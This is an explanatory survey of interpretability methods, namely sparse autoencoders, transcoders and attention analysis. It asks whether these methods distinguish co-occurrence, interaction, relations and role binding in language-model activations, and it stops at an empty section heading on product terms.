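# Methods that decompose how neural-network features interact, and whether they recover relations and bindings

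## Background: feature dictionaries and the parts of a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability research examines a trained neural network's weights and internal signals to work out how the network produces its output. Most of the work concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At every layer, the model has an activation vector for each token, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Individual entries rarely correspond to anything a person could name, so researchers look for ways to rewrite the vector in terms people can interpret. Since about 2023, their main tool has been the sparse dictionary, a large collection of directions of which only a few make up any given vector.

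### Activation vectors as sums of features

Sparse dictionaries rest on the assumption that an activation vector x is a weighted sum. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_m v_m

Each v_i is a vector of length one that stands for some property of the input, and a_i is the strength of that property on this input. Such a direction is called a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. On any one input, nearly all the a_i are zero. To find a_i, one takes the inner product of x with v_i, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives a_i exactly if the feature directions are all perpendicular to one another, and approximately if they are nearly perpendicular.

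A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model probably has use for far more than m properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small, purpose-built networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting feature directions overlap, which is called superposition. The paper said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", though most dictionary methods now assume superposition.

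Overlap causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs must add up to at least d(d − m)/m, a bound that Shi and colleagues take from the mathematics of frames. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 90,000. Spread over about 100 million pairs, this allows a typical overlap as small as 0.03. One active feature then barely changes the reading of another, but thousands active at once would overwhelm it.

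Shi and colleagues work through a small example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, and the network stores h = f_1 − f_2. A decoder built from the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers f_1 as ReLU(h) and f_2 as ReLU(−h). It is right whenever at most one feature is present. If both are present, h is zero and the decoder finds neither. Similarly, if three features lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, any one of them alone can be recovered exactly, but all three at equal strength cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features. So superposition works well for features that appear alone but badly for certain combinations. That is a problem for studying relations, which need at least two items present.

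### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

The designer of a toy model knows the feature directions. For a real language model nobody does, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of estimating them from a large sample of activation vectors. It is a small separate network with a very wide hidden layer, and training it leaves the language model untouched. The baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe consists of an encoder and a decoder:

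z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, a dictionary unit that should correspond to a feature. The encoder takes the inner product of the centred input with that latent's row of W_enc and adds a bias, which acts as a threshold. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by its column of W_dec and sums the products, so the columns of W_dec serve as the v_i above. The output, x̂, is the rebuilt vector.

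Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction loss. The sum of the activations is a sparsity penalty, usually called L1, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every vector over thousands of latents, and training would do little to make any one latent match something recognisable.

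An autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty can halve every activation and double every decoder column, which halves the penalty but leaves x̂ unchanged. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the standard fix, which is to hold the decoder columns to length one. The penalty also pushes all activations towards zero, including the correct ones. Gao and colleagues avoid both problems by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and the autoencoder is trained on reconstruction loss alone, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. The JumpReLU autoencoder penalises the number of active latents and ignores their size. The ReLU and top-k forms are both still in use, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) starts from both.

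To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the activation vector is x = (3, 2, 0.1) and the dictionary has four latents. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, all biases are zero, and k is 2.

| Latent | Direction | Inner product with x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| wolf | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.72 | 0 |
| chase | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

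The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 0), which misses x by 0.1 in the last entry, a squared error of 0.01. The score of 1.72 for "wolf" is interference, nearly all of it due to that latent's overlap with "dog", and the top-2 rule removes it. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2 instead, activations of 3 and 2 would give an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 1.00. Lowering both by 0.1 raises the error to 0.03 and cuts the penalty to 0.96, so the total falls from 1.01 to 0.99. The L1 penalty therefore favors activations that are slightly too small.

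Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Large dictionaries tend to fill up with dead latents, which no longer respond to any input, and without countermeasures up to 90% of latents can be dead. The team reduced the share to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Even so, when they replaced GPT-4's original activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

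Good reconstruction from few latents does not establish that the latents are the network's own features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input, which could reconstruct every vector perfectly and have no structure worth studying. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. In their survey, they therefore grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder can predict the property from the vector better than a guess made without the vector. Higher up, changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the mechanism the researcher claims. At the highest level, a feature-based explanation correctly predicts cases that were not used to build it. Attaching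 a plausible label to a latent supports a claim near the lowest level.

### The residual stream and the MLP

The vectors in question come from inside a transformer, the architecture of GPT-style language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that much interpretability work now follows. Each token starts out as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, and each block contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Every layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result back to them:

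x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, its value at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector into one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these logits are converted into probabilities for the next token. Most models also normalise the vector before each layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that this normalisation is a linear map plus a constant if its scaling factor is held fixed.

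The MLP processes each position separately. It takes the inner product of the position's vector with each row of an input matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each result. The resulting neuron activations are the weights in a sum of output vectors. In the gated MLPs of many recent models, each neuron multiplies two inner products with the input, one of them passed through the nonlinear function first. Multiplication lets the effect of one feature depend on the value of another, which a plain sum cannot do.

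### Transcoders

Tracing a feature through an MLP is hard because an SAE latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP with a transcoder, a much wider MLP with sparse activations. A transcoder has almost the same equations as an SAE, but it learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using the reconstruction loss ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖². Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the input activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The researchers inspected 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which were which, and found 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that transcoder latents are less interpretable than SAE latents.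 Recent transcoders are large, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses ones with 163,840 latents per layer. A cross-layer transcoder also learns to predict its contribution to the output of every later MLP.

A transcoder can match the MLP's output without computing it in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many latents are near copies of single MLP neurons, with closely aligned input and output directions. These copies account for around half or more of all latent activations in late layers but are much rarer in early layers. The remaining latents vary more between training runs and agree poorly with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neuron copies may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn, but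 their figures only partly support this. In a transcoder with 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. With a million latents, 22,000 had a match, but only 10,500 of those were copies.

### What an attention head computes

Since an MLP works on one position at a time, any information that passes from one word to another has to go through attention. An attention layer consists of several heads that work independently and add their results to the residual stream. Take a query position q, where the head will write, and a key position k, which is either q itself or an earlier position. (This k has nothing to do with the k of a top-k autoencoder.) The head multiplies the residual stream vector x_q by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and x_k by a matrix W_K to get a key. The inner product of query and key is the attention score:

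score(q, k) = (W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k) = x_q^T W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

The superscript T marks a transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x_q when x_k is fixed and linear in x_k when x_q is fixed. Swapping the two vectors generally changes the score, because W_QK need not be symmetric.

The head divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the query vector. A softmax then exponentiates the results and divides each by their total. These positive weights, which add up to one, form the attention pattern. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises from 0 to 2, the first position's weight drops to about 0.42, although its own score is unchanged. A weight therefore depends on the other positions' scores as well as on the match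 between one query and one key.

The weights determine how much each position contributes. For what it contributes, the head multiplies x_k by a matrix W_V to get a value, and a matrix W_O turns the weighted sum of values into the head's output:

output at q = Σ_k pattern(q, k) W_O W_V x_k

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head's two jobs are separable. W_QK determines where the head looks, and the output-value product W_O W_V determines what it moves. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) treats the query-key part as already legible because anyone can plot an attention pattern. A plot shows where the head looked but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that, for many prompts, why a head looks where it does is the crux of the computation, and they look for the reason in pairs of query and key features.

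### What a list of active latents leaves out

If the vectors for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" activate only the latents for dog, cat and chase, each at the same strength in both, the two vectors are identical, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. They trace the concern to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing such directed relations.

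Current language models can say which animal ran away, so the difference must exist somewhere inside them. It might lie in more specific latents, such as one for a cat being chased, in the token positions where the latents are active, or in the attention scores between those positions. A list of latents also omits how the network computes one latent from others, a limitation of standard SAEs that *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) criticizes. A method can fix this second omission without fixing the first. For example, it might find that the latents for dog, cat and chase are often active together, or even that they jointly raise the probability of some next word, without showing which animal did the chasing.

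## Co-occurrence, interaction, relation and binding

Interpretability papers sometimes use "interaction" for any link between features, even a purely statistical one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs in which each latent has its own timescale for how long its activity persists through a text. The researchers measured how often pairs of latents were active together in 512 documents and found that the latents formed topic groups. The paper calls this "meaningful cross-feature interaction". But two latents can be active together just because a document is about their shared topic, without either altering the other's effect. Describing what a method has found therefore requires distinguishing between co-occurrence, interaction, relation and binding.

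### Definitions

Co-occurrence is a statistic of the data. If a and b are the activations of two features, a common measure is their covariance,

Cov(a, b) = E[ab] − E[a] E[b]

where E stands for the average over a sample of text. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and that, in 1,000 sentences, "dog" is active in 100, "cat" in 80 and both in 40. If the two were independent, about 8 sentences would have both, so they co-occur five times as often as chance predicts. The covariance is 0.04 − 0.008 = 0.032. Other measures rescale the same counts. The phi coefficient divides the covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives 0.39. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of sentences with both features by the number with at least one, 40 out of 140, which gives 0.29. All of these stay the same if a and b trade places, and all of them depend on the sample. A collection of veterinary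 notes would give different figures for the same network.

Interaction is a property of a function. Let f(a, b) be some output of the network, such as the logit of a particular next word, with the rest of the input held fixed. The two features interact in f if

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) ≠ 0

The left-hand side compares the effect of switching on a when b is on, f(1,1) − f(0,1), with the effect when b is off, f(1,0) − f(0,0). If f is a weighted sum, the two effects are equal and the interaction is zero.

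| Function | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 3b | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| a AND b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| exactly one of a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

For a smooth function, the counterpart is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b, which measures the interaction at a single point. Neither formula depends on how often the features are active, and f(1,1) is defined even if no text activates both.

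The size of an interaction depends on which output we measure. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a logit of −4 + 2a + 2b has no interaction. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the logit's four values into probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which have an interaction of 0.28. The size also depends on the range of the inputs. ReLU(a + b − 1) has an interaction of 1 when both inputs go from 0 to 1, but none when both go from 1 to 2, because the function equals a + b − 1 there.

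A relation links two items and can hold in one direction but not the other. If R(a, b) means "a chased b", then R(dog, cat) can be true while R(cat, dog) is false. Mathematically, R is a set of ordered pairs. A few relations, such as "is next to", always hold in both directions, so a symmetric measure loses nothing by ignoring the order of the items. For "chased" or "is the capital of", a method needs a quantity that can differ between (a, b) and (b, a), such as an attention score.

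Binding assigns particular items in an input to particular roles or attributes. In "the dog chased the cat", the dog is the agent (the one who acts) and the cat is the patient (the one acted on). Binding and relations often occur together, but each can occur without the other. A model can store a relation, such as Paris being the capital of France, independently of any input. In "a red square and a blue circle", the model has to match colours with shapes, although the phrase states no relation between the square and the circle. Stored knowledge can interfere with binding. Dogs presumably chase cats more often than cats chase dogs, but a reader of "the cat chased the dog" still has to make the cat the agent.

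### Adding roles to the list does not help

Since a list of the latents for dog, cat and chase is the same for both sentences, an obvious repair is to add features for the roles. Suppose the network represents each animal by the sum of its own vector and the vector of its role, and then adds the two animals together:

"the dog chased the cat": (dog + agent) + (cat + patient)

"the cat chased the dog": (cat + agent) + (dog + patient)

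Both lines sum to dog + cat + agent + patient. Adding the vector for "chase" would change both sums equally. No later layer can tell the two apart from this vector, because the same input always leads to the same output.

A list of latents leaves it unclear which animal has which role only when one vector represents both animals and both roles. A transformer has a separate vector for each token, so if the vector at "dog" were dog + agent and the vector at "cat" were cat + patient, a list of latents for each position would be enough. However, GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the vector at "dog" cannot depend on later words and is the same in "the dog chased the cat" as in "the dog was chased by the cat". The model can work out the dog's role only at a later position, where one vector may contain information about both animals.

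Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for roles at such a position. They took the vector at the sentence's final full stop from GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, and the vector at a special summary token from BERT, which reads in both directions. They compared sentences like "the lawyer saved the author" with passive versions of the same event and with versions in which the two people swapped roles. The vectors' similarity depended on whether the sentences had the same syntax, but not on whether the roles were the same or reversed. Human raters' similarity judgments, by contrast, did reflect the roles. The researchers found little evidence of role information in any subset of the hidden units, but some attention heads captured the roles robustly, whatever the syntax. These models date from 2018 to 2023 and have at most 8 billion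 parameters, so larger and newer models may do better. Still, if a model's role information is mostly in its attention heads, an SAE trained on its residual stream could miss it.

### Four hard cases

Features can co-occur without interacting. "Dog" and "leash" turn up in the same sentences, but if the logit for "walk" is 2 × dog + 3 × leash, each adds the same amount whether or not the other is active. Similarly, an SAE's decoder outputs a weighted sum of its latents, so no two latents interact in the rebuilt vector, however often they are active together. Any interaction between them happens in what the network does with the vector afterwards. A further test in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* also shows co-occurrence but not interaction. When a new document continued the previous document's subject, a latent's usual partners were more active than when the subject changed, and randomly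 chosen latents had no such gap. That is good evidence that the groups follow the subject, but the subject alone could explain the gap, without any interaction between the latents.

Other features interact but rarely co-occur. In the superposition example where two features share one dimension, the decoder recovers the first as ReLU(f_1 − f_2). The result is 1 if only f_1 is present and 0 in the other three cases, so the interaction is −1. The network can store the two features this way because they seldom appear together, so a search for co-occurring latents would miss the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas raise a similar worry about dictionary learning, which may find "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture" because it is too rare. To find interactions like these, a researcher can work from the weights, or set both features by hand and run the network, though the second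 method may give the network an input unlike anything in its training data.

More generally, correlations in the data are poor predictors of the effects of changing a latent. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes experiments with SAEs on text with known concepts. Each latent corresponded to at most one concept, but steering with a latent (changing its activation while the model runs) generally affected many concepts. This happened even when concepts were uniformly distributed in the SAEs' training data. The correlational measures did not reveal these effects, although an effect on several concepts is not an interaction as defined above.

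A neuron can compute an interaction between features without binding them to roles. Suppose a neuron computes the symmetric AND ReLU(dog + cat − 1), where each feature is either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if both animals are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1. It outputs 1 for both "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Adding the verb, as in ReLU(dog + cat + chase − 2), does not change this. ReLU(2 × dog + cat − 2) weights the two animals differently but also outputs 1 for both sentences, because none of its inputs depends on who did what. Such a neuron may well be useful, for example to make the word "animals" more likely, and a method that finds it has found a real part of the network's computation.

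A dictionary can also represent binding without interaction if it has latents for items in roles. "The dog chased the cat" then activates "dog as agent", "chase" and "cat as patient", while "The cat chased the dog" activates "cat as agent", "chase" and "dog as patient". The lists of active latents differ, and so do the sums of their vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas explain how a network could form such features by multiplying each item's vector by a matrix that depends on the item's role. A list of active latents is then enough to show which item has which role, at least for a sentence with one event.

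*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) showed how this proposal fails for two events. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" gives the set {John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient}. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" gives the same set, because "Mary as patient" doesn't specify whether she is loved or hated. Making the roles specific to the verb, with a feature for Mary as the patient of loving, would distinguish these two sentences. It would not distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest a feature for being the agent of a loving of Mary, but object that this approach would take about as many features as a language has sentences. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, there would be 2,000 simple role features, but 100 million features if each combination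 of agent, verb and patient had its own. The GPT-4 dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents.

They also point out that "Mary as subject" and "Mary as object" have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels. The label "dog as agent" is a researcher's summary of the texts that activate a latent, and the latent may respond to any dog that a sentence mentions first. In "the dog was chased by the cat", a latent for the dog as agent should be inactive, while a latent for a first-mentioned dog would be active.

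### What co-occurrence studies have found

In a 2024 summer research project, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied which SAE latents co-occur in the small open models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They measured how often each pair of latents was active on the same token and compared this with the product of the two latents' separate rates, which is the rate expected if they were independent. Many pairs co-occurred much less often than expected, and some more often. To find clusters, they scored each pair by Jaccard similarity and removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. This left most latents on their own and a small fraction in clusters.

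One Gemma cluster responds to the token "of" in phrases about quantity. One of its latents is active for all of these phrases, and others are active for "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" latents are both active, the phrase describes a quantity in between, such as "most of". Their relative strengths vary with the quantity, with the "some of" latent stronger for "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger for "almost all of". A cluster in GPT-2 Small has a latent for each day of the week, plus one that looks like a second Tuesday latent. When this extra latent is active together with any day's latent, the token has no space before the day's name. This would be hard to discover by studying the extra latent alone, so clusters can help researchers interpret latents.

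Clarke and colleagues left open whether co-occurrence has any meaningful connection to causal effects inside the model. They also found that wider SAEs had fewer and smaller clusters. They suggested that a small dictionary may have room only for "red" and "circle", while a larger one has room for a "red circle" latent. The combination of "red" and "circle" would then result from the SAE's limited size, and might reflect nothing in the language model. A small dictionary can also lose information. For a text about a red circle and a blue square, the latents for red, blue, circle and square would be active, with no record of which colour goes with which shape. A "red circle" latent records the pairing, as "dog as agent" does for roles.

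Co-occurrence over longer spans of text is easier to measure but even less informative about who did what. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, even if they were never active in the same sentence. They measured this for about 16,000 latents from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 50,000 documents. When they divided the latents into two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Latents in the same group also had decoder directions far more similar than chance would produce.

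Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained models to encode bags of words, which record the words that occur in a piece of internet text but not their order. Correlations between words affected how the models arranged the feature directions and led to semantic clusters like those other researchers have seen in real language models. The models had no information about who did what to whom, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" are the same bag of words. Finding such clusters in a language model is therefore no evidence that it represents relations.

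Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, measured which latents activate together and also intervened on the groups they found. Separately for each prompt, such as a question about the capital of China, they linked latents in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then removed latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and examined the connected groups that remained. Some groups corresponded to a country, which the paper calls a concept. Others corresponded to the kind of fact the prompt asked for, such as a capital or a currency, which it calls a relation.

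The researchers then set one group's latents to zero and raised another's. When they replaced the China group with the Nigeria group, the model gave the answer for Nigeria. Across ten countries, replacing the country succeeded 96% of the time, replacing the relation 93%, and replacing both at once 90%. Using only the most influential latent from each group lowered these rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. The researchers picked the groups by hand, partly by checking how each one affected the output, so these rates are better evidence of what well-chosen groups can do than of how well the grouping method works on its own.

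These experiments show that the groups affect the model's answers, but the model could produce those answers without an ordered relation, or even an interaction. Suppose the China group adds 1 to the logits of "Beijing", "yuan" and "Chinese", and the capital group adds 1 to those of "Beijing", "Abuja" and every other capital. "Beijing" then scores 2 and the others score 1, so addition alone gives the right answer. Deng and colleagues describe the groups similarly, as promoting words related to a country or to a type of fact. Order does not matter here either, because "China" and "capital" cannot trade places in the question. The method did badly on tasks where such promotion is less plausible. Replacing the relation group never made the model give a verb's synonym, antonym or past tense. The researchers note that a great many words could be a synonym or antonym of some other word, which leaves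 no fixed set of words to promote, and they suspect that attention heads are a better place to look for such relations.

### Three questions about any method

The quantities these methods compute differ in whether they describe the data, the weights or one input. Clarke and colleagues' Jaccard scores describe which features of one SAE activate together in a sample of text. Deng and colleagues' correlations describe a single prompt, so the team had to compare groups across prompts to find which recurred. The weights are the same for every sentence, so a table of weights cannot contain the binding for a particular sentence. It can contain the mechanism by which the model would treat the two dog and cat sentences differently, but checking this requires applying the table to both sentences.

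One has to check whether a method's feature pairs are ordered and, if so, what the order represents. Deng and colleagues draw arrows between latents, but the arrows run from one layer to the next, and the underlying correlation is symmetric. In attention, the query and key are computed differently, but in a left-to-right model the key cannot come from a later position than the query, so word order affects which one comes from the agent. When the model reads "cat" in "the dog chased the cat", the query comes from the patient and a key comes from the agent, but this is reversed in "the dog was chased by the cat".

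If a description stays the same when two items exchange roles, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", it has missed the binding. But a description can also change for the wrong reason. Latents that encode which animal comes first and which comes second would distinguish these two sentences, and would wrongly give "the cat was chased by the dog" the same description as "the cat chased the dog". A correct description makes the cat the agent and the dog the patient in "the cat chased the dog", and keeps the original roles in "the cat was chased by the dog", where only the wording has changed.

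## Dictionaries that include products or role-specific copies of features

A latent for "dog as agent" can show that a dog did the chasing, but a list of latents does not show that this latent is related to the one for "dog as patient". A network may well build both from the same dog vector. Wattenberg and Viégas work out what a dictionary would find in that case. Later researchers have looked for such shared vectors in real activations, or added products of latents to the dictionary.

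### Matrix binding and echo features

A network can store an ordered pair (x, y) in one vector by multiplying each item by its own fixed matrix and adding the results:

r = Ax + By

Suppose dog is (1, 0, 0, 0) and cat is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A, the agent's matrix, leave vectors unchanged, and let B, the patient's matrix, move the first two entries to the last two places. "The dog chased the cat" then gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and "the cat chased the dog" gives (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding the word vectors without these matrices would give (1, 1, 0, 0) for both. In a space with many dimensions, two random orthogonal matrices (ones that preserve lengths and angles) work about as well, because the agent and patient copies of a feature, Av_i and Bv_i, are nearly perpendicular.

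Wattenberg and Viégas simplify this to z = x + Ay. There are m features, and each is present in x with probability 1/m and, independently, in y with the same probability. If a_i and b_i are 1 for the features present in x and y and 0 for the rest, then

z = (a_1 v_1 + … + a_m v_m) + (b_1 Av_1 + … + b_m Av_m)

This is a sparse sum over 2m nearly perpendicular directions, the kind of data that SAEs handle well. An SAE trained on many such vectors should therefore find 2m features, each original v_i and its copy Av_i. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A list of three items would give three versions of each concept. In a binary tree built by applying r = M_1 c_1 + M_2 c_2 at every node, each extra level doubles the number of possible versions.

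Such an SAE would record the binding, because which copy is active depends on the role. It would not record the linear map A, so nothing in the dictionary would connect v_dog with Av_dog, and a researcher might mistake them for unrelated or redundant features. The paper proposes checking whether a single linear map sends many latents to their apparent duplicates, which would be strong evidence for echo features.

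Echoes could also complicate steering. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token, so that each token's vector becomes t_i + At_(i−1). A toxic current token then adds v_tox to the vector, and a toxic previous token adds Av_tox. A classifier trained only on the last, harmless token of each prompt could learn Av_tox and predict toxicity well. But subtracting Av_tox from every vector might do little to reduce toxic output if the network relies mainly on v_tox to produce it.

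Attention resembles matrix binding, with a head's W_O W_V in place of A. However, a head's output matrix has low rank, so it preserves only part of the vector, and different heads' matrices need not be far from the identity or have nearly perpendicular effects. If A were close to the identity, v_dog and Av_dog would be nearly the same, and an SAE might well merge them and lose the role. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural and their setting as idealised.

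### Outer-product binding

Another way to bind two vectors is to take their outer product, r = xy^T, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of x times the j-th entry of y. With dog = (1, 0) and cat = (0, 1), the pair (dog, cat) has its only 1 in row 1, column 2, and (cat, dog) has it in row 2, column 1. Since the table has n² entries and the network's vector has only n, a projection π must compress it:

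r = π(xy^T) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j π(v_i v_j^T)

Outer-product binding gives every pair its own direction. With m = 1,000 features, that is up to 1,000,000 directions, compared with 2,000 for matrix binding. Each pair is also much rarer than its parts. If a feature is present in x with probability 1/1,000, and likewise in y, a sample of 10 million vectors contains each echo feature about 10,000 times but each pair only about 10 times. Training an SAE lowers the average error over the sample, and a latent that helps with only 10 vectors barely changes that average. The dictionary may also be too small, since 16,384 latents could cover only 1.6% of the pairs. In real text some pairs are far more common than others, so an SAE would probably find the common ones and miss the rest, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "dark matter".

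The count of m² assumes that either item can be any feature. In the tensor product representations that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, one vector is a filler, such as "dog", and the other is a role, such as "agent", so the number of pairs is only the number of fillers times the number of roles. For a fixed role vector, the projected outer product is linear in the filler, so it equals a matrix times the filler. Tensor product binding with a fixed set of roles is therefore matrix binding with one matrix per role, and an SAE should find echoes.

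### Tests on trained networks

The direct test would be to bind vectors with a known matrix and train an SAE on the results. Two recent synthetic data sets instead generate activations by adding feature vectors, with no rule that binds one feature to another. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) includes correlations in which features occur together, while in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) features co-occur only by chance.

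*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) comes closer, using real activations. Zhang and McCoy combined 77 occupations and 5 verbs in sentences like "the linguist will see the student." and took the vector at the full stop from three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They also tested three embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector. For each model they trained an encoder with one vector per word and one per role. The encoder sums the outer products of each word's vector with its role's vector, then applies a linear map. It explained over 60% of the variance in the language models' vectors and over 90% in the embedding models'.

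From this encoder they built an SAE with one latent for each pairing of a word and a role, such as "actor as subject", without training it as an SAE. It reconstructed 92% to 99% of the variance, slightly less than ordinary top-k SAEs. They also measured how reliably latents responded more to sentences with a given word in a given role than to other sentences. The constructed latents scored 95% to 100%, and the top-k latents 73% to 98%. This measure is a weak test of whether latents distinguish roles, though. A latent for "linguist" in either role would score about 99% for "linguist as subject", because only one in 77 of the other sentences has the linguist as object.

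Their linear classifiers are better evidence. If a vector encoded two people but not their order, a classifier could identify the subject only about half the time. In EmbeddingGemma, separate classifiers identified the subject and the object with 99.8% and 99.9% accuracy. Classifiers calculated from the trained encoder, using the same word vectors for both roles, were just as accurate. So each role seems to have its own copy of the features, built from shared word vectors. But the subject always comes first in these sentences, so the copies could equally represent "first person mentioned" and "second person mentioned".

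McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether the copies follow a shared rule. They trained a similar encoder on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still predicted the network's vectors for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. An encoder with an unrelated direction for each word in each role could not have learned "scientist as subject" from that training data. They also edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

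The matrices seem to depend on the network's task. When small networks learned to copy, reverse or interleave letters, their vectors fitted an encoder whose roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, but not one that gave every letter the same role. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on input order, the encoder with a single role worked well. McCoy and colleagues chose the roles beforehand in all these experiments. A good fit shows that those roles suffice to describe the vectors, but the network may use simpler ones.

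In 2024 Wattenberg and Viégas hoped for a way to factor a dictionary's many context-specific latents into their parts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) did this for a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's, so giving each combination its own direction takes 192 directions. The researchers replaced these with 64 square vectors, 3 state vectors and a linear map from the activation to a table that binds squares to states. This version needed 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and both versions were 99% accurate. When the researchers used either version to change a square's contents inside the model, the predicted moves changed as the rules require, with almost no errors. But they knew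 the squares and states in advance, whereas someone studying a language model's latents would also have to discover the fillers and roles.

### Adding product terms to the decoder

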